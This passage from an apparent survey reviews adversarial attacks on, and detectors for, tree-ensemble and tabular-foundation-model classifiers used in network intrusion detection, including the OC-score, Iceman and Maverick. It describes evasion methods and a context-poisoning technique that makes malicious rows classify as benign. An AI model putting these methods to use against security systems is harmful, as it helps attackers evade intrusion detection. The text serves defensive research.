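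A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a row, such as whether its duration is under two seconds, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. A small change in duration usually leaves the test results the same, so the output stays constant until one of them changes, and then it jumps. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM fails, as do attacks that estimate gradients from the model's scores.

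Testing with only one attack can make a tree-based classifier look safer than it is. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested random forests and XGBoost on four security datasets, including HIKARI, in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. XGBoost had a robustness score of about 0.98 under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients. Its score was only about 0.36 under Square Attack, which uses the model's scores without estimating gradients. A detector benchmark that used only ZOO would have few successful adversarial flows to test.

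Many detectors don't work on trees either. Artifact and LID need hidden layers. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) points out that methods which examine the decision boundary around an input, as MANDA's boundary score does, work badly on tree ensembles because their output is a step function. MANDA's manifold score needs only class probabilities, so it could still run on a random forest.

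Devos and colleagues designed a detector for tree ensembles. It records which leaf an input reaches in each of the $M$ trees. They call this list of leaves the output configuration, and expect adversarial examples to produce configurations that are rare in the training data. Even a small ensemble can have far more possible configurations than training rows. Eight small trees trained on a housing table with 20,600 rows had 385,214 possible configurations.

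If $l_m(x)$ is the leaf that input $x$ reaches in tree $m$, the score is

$$\text{OC-score}(x) = \min_{x' \in R_{\hat y}} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[l_m(x) \neq l_m(x')\right]$$

Here $R_{\hat y}$ contains the correctly classified training examples whose label matches the prediction for $x$. The sum counts the trees in which $x$ and a training example reach different leaves. Suppose a forest of five trees labels a flow benign, and the flow reaches leaves 4, 2, 7, 1 and 3. If the closest benign training flow reaches leaves 4, 5, 7, 6 and 3, the two flows differ in the second and fourth trees, so the score is 2. Feature scaling doesn't affect the comparison, but duplicates do, because a copy of a training flow scores zero.

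Devos and colleagues tested the OC-score on eight datasets, none of them made of network flows, with three types of tree ensemble. They used adversarial examples of three sizes: the smallest change that flipped the label, and changes of up to two and five times the median of these smallest changes. The OC-score performed best overall against all three sizes. A simpler method measured the model's uncertainty as $1-|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. On a dataset of speech sounds, this uncertainty averaged 0.017 for normal inputs, 0.68 for the smallest changes and 0.008 for the largest. The largest changes made the model more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so the simpler method ranked those adversarial examples as safer than normal inputs.

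The tests used clean inputs from the same data as the training set and evasion attacks that did not try to keep the OC-score low. Unaltered traffic from a new family of network attacks might reach unusual leaves, which would cause the false alarms described above. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2023 as *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*.

Two later papers by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compare the OC-score with new detectors on security data, and they report conflicting results on how well the OC-score works. The first, *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, presents Iceman. Iceman uses a program to analyse all small changes to each training sample, records the regions where the label would flip, and flags inputs in or near those regions. The second, *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion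 Detection Systems*, presents Maverick, which trains an autoencoder on normal output configurations.

Both papers use CIC-IoV-2024, a dataset of messages between the electronic components of a car. The OC-score's AUC on it is 0.38 in the Iceman paper and 1.000 in the Maverick paper, and neither paper cites the other. The Iceman paper protected a forest of 25 trees. The Maverick paper protected a forest of 254, so its score is based on comparing many more leaves. The attacks also differed, since the Maverick paper generated them on a substitute model and changed only certain parts of each message.

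The two AUCs may measure different things. The Iceman paper reports a true-positive rate of 50% and a true-negative rate of 74% for the OC-score in this test. It describes an equal mixture of altered and clean samples, on which these rates would give an accuracy of 62%, but the reported accuracy is 56%. The rates may instead describe how well the system separates benign from malicious messages after correcting the flagged ones. That would also explain why the same table includes GROOT, a method for training robust forests that doesn't flag altered inputs.

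Iceman's own near-perfect results come from a favourable test. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used the same analysis program to build the detector and generate some of the attacks, so those attacks were familiar in much the same sense as TAD's.

Maverick's main advantage is speed. It took an average of 74 microseconds per message on CIC-IoV-2024, compared with 6,299 for the OC-score, and a fast in-car network can carry a new message every 112 microseconds. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also found that its performance stayed steady as the share of adversarial samples varied from 0% to 10%. But they say Maverick needs retraining when the classifier learns new attack types or when normal traffic changes, and they don't report how many false alarms it would raise before it is retrained.

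### Malware, fraud and other tables

Evidence from outside network security is thinner. Grosse and colleagues tried their batch test on both malware features and images. Carlini and Wagner later defeated it on images but did not repeat the malware experiments. Malware features are often yes-or-no entries, such as whether an app asks to read text messages. An attacker can add a request more easily than remove one that the malware needs, so they face the same one-way limits as with traffic. A detector that fails on images won't necessarily fail on malware features, but it needs a separate adaptive test on them.

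Research on fraud has concentrated on attacks. Cartella and colleagues adapted query-based attacks to avoid changing columns a fraudster can't edit and to account for the special thresholds used when fraud is rare. According to Itzhakev and colleagues, that study measured how often the attacks succeeded, how many important columns they changed and whether the values were valid, but not whether the columns were consistent with one another. Itzhakev and colleagues came closer to testing detection on other tables with their own anomaly detectors, which worked with four tree-based classifiers because the detectors don't need hidden layers.

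TabularBench standardises tests across several kinds of table. Nassiri and colleagues describe it as a benchmark of robustness under realistic constraints. It evaluates deep-learning models for tabular data, not separate adversarial detectors. A detector study could reuse its constraints, but would also have to measure false-positive rates on clean rows and add attacks aimed at the detector.

### Tabular foundation models

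Nassiri and colleagues tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, alongside XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. A tabular foundation model is a newer type of classifier that is trained in advance on a large collection of tables. To classify a new row, it takes that row and a set of labelled examples, called the context, as input, without further training. Each of five trials used 2,000 labelled rows and 1,000 test rows.

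They trained a small neural network to imitate each model, altered test rows by running a version of PGD on the imitation, and tested the altered rows on the original model. They also added random noise with the same budget, to separate weakness to deliberate attack from general sensitivity to disturbance. The table shows the largest difference between the two success rates on CIC-IDS2017, in percentage points.

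| Model | Largest advantage over random noise | Budget at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 | 0.20 |
| TabICL | 35.1 | 0.05 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 | 0.30 |

At a budget of 0.50, random noise fooled TabICL nearly as often as the attack did. Detector studies could use the same control by counting how often the detector flags rows with harmless noise.

After the researchers removed the seven columns that were too informative by themselves, the attacks could change every remaining feature. The attacks were not required to follow any rules about valid traffic, and Nassiri and colleagues state that the altered rows may not correspond to traffic a network could carry.

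Attackers can also poison the context. Nassiri and colleagues took a few context rows, set some of their features to an extreme value (10 standard deviations above the average), and labelled them benign. With 10 such rows among 2,000 from CIC-IDS2017, malicious test rows with the same extreme values were classified as benign 95.9% of the time by TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% by TabICL. The poisoning hardly affected accuracy on ordinary rows.

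The study includes no adversarial detector, so it can't show whether one would catch these rows. A detector with its own clean reference data should easily flag a value 10 standard deviations from the mean. But a detector that measured the distance to the nearest row in the poisoned context could find a close match labelled benign and let the malicious row through.
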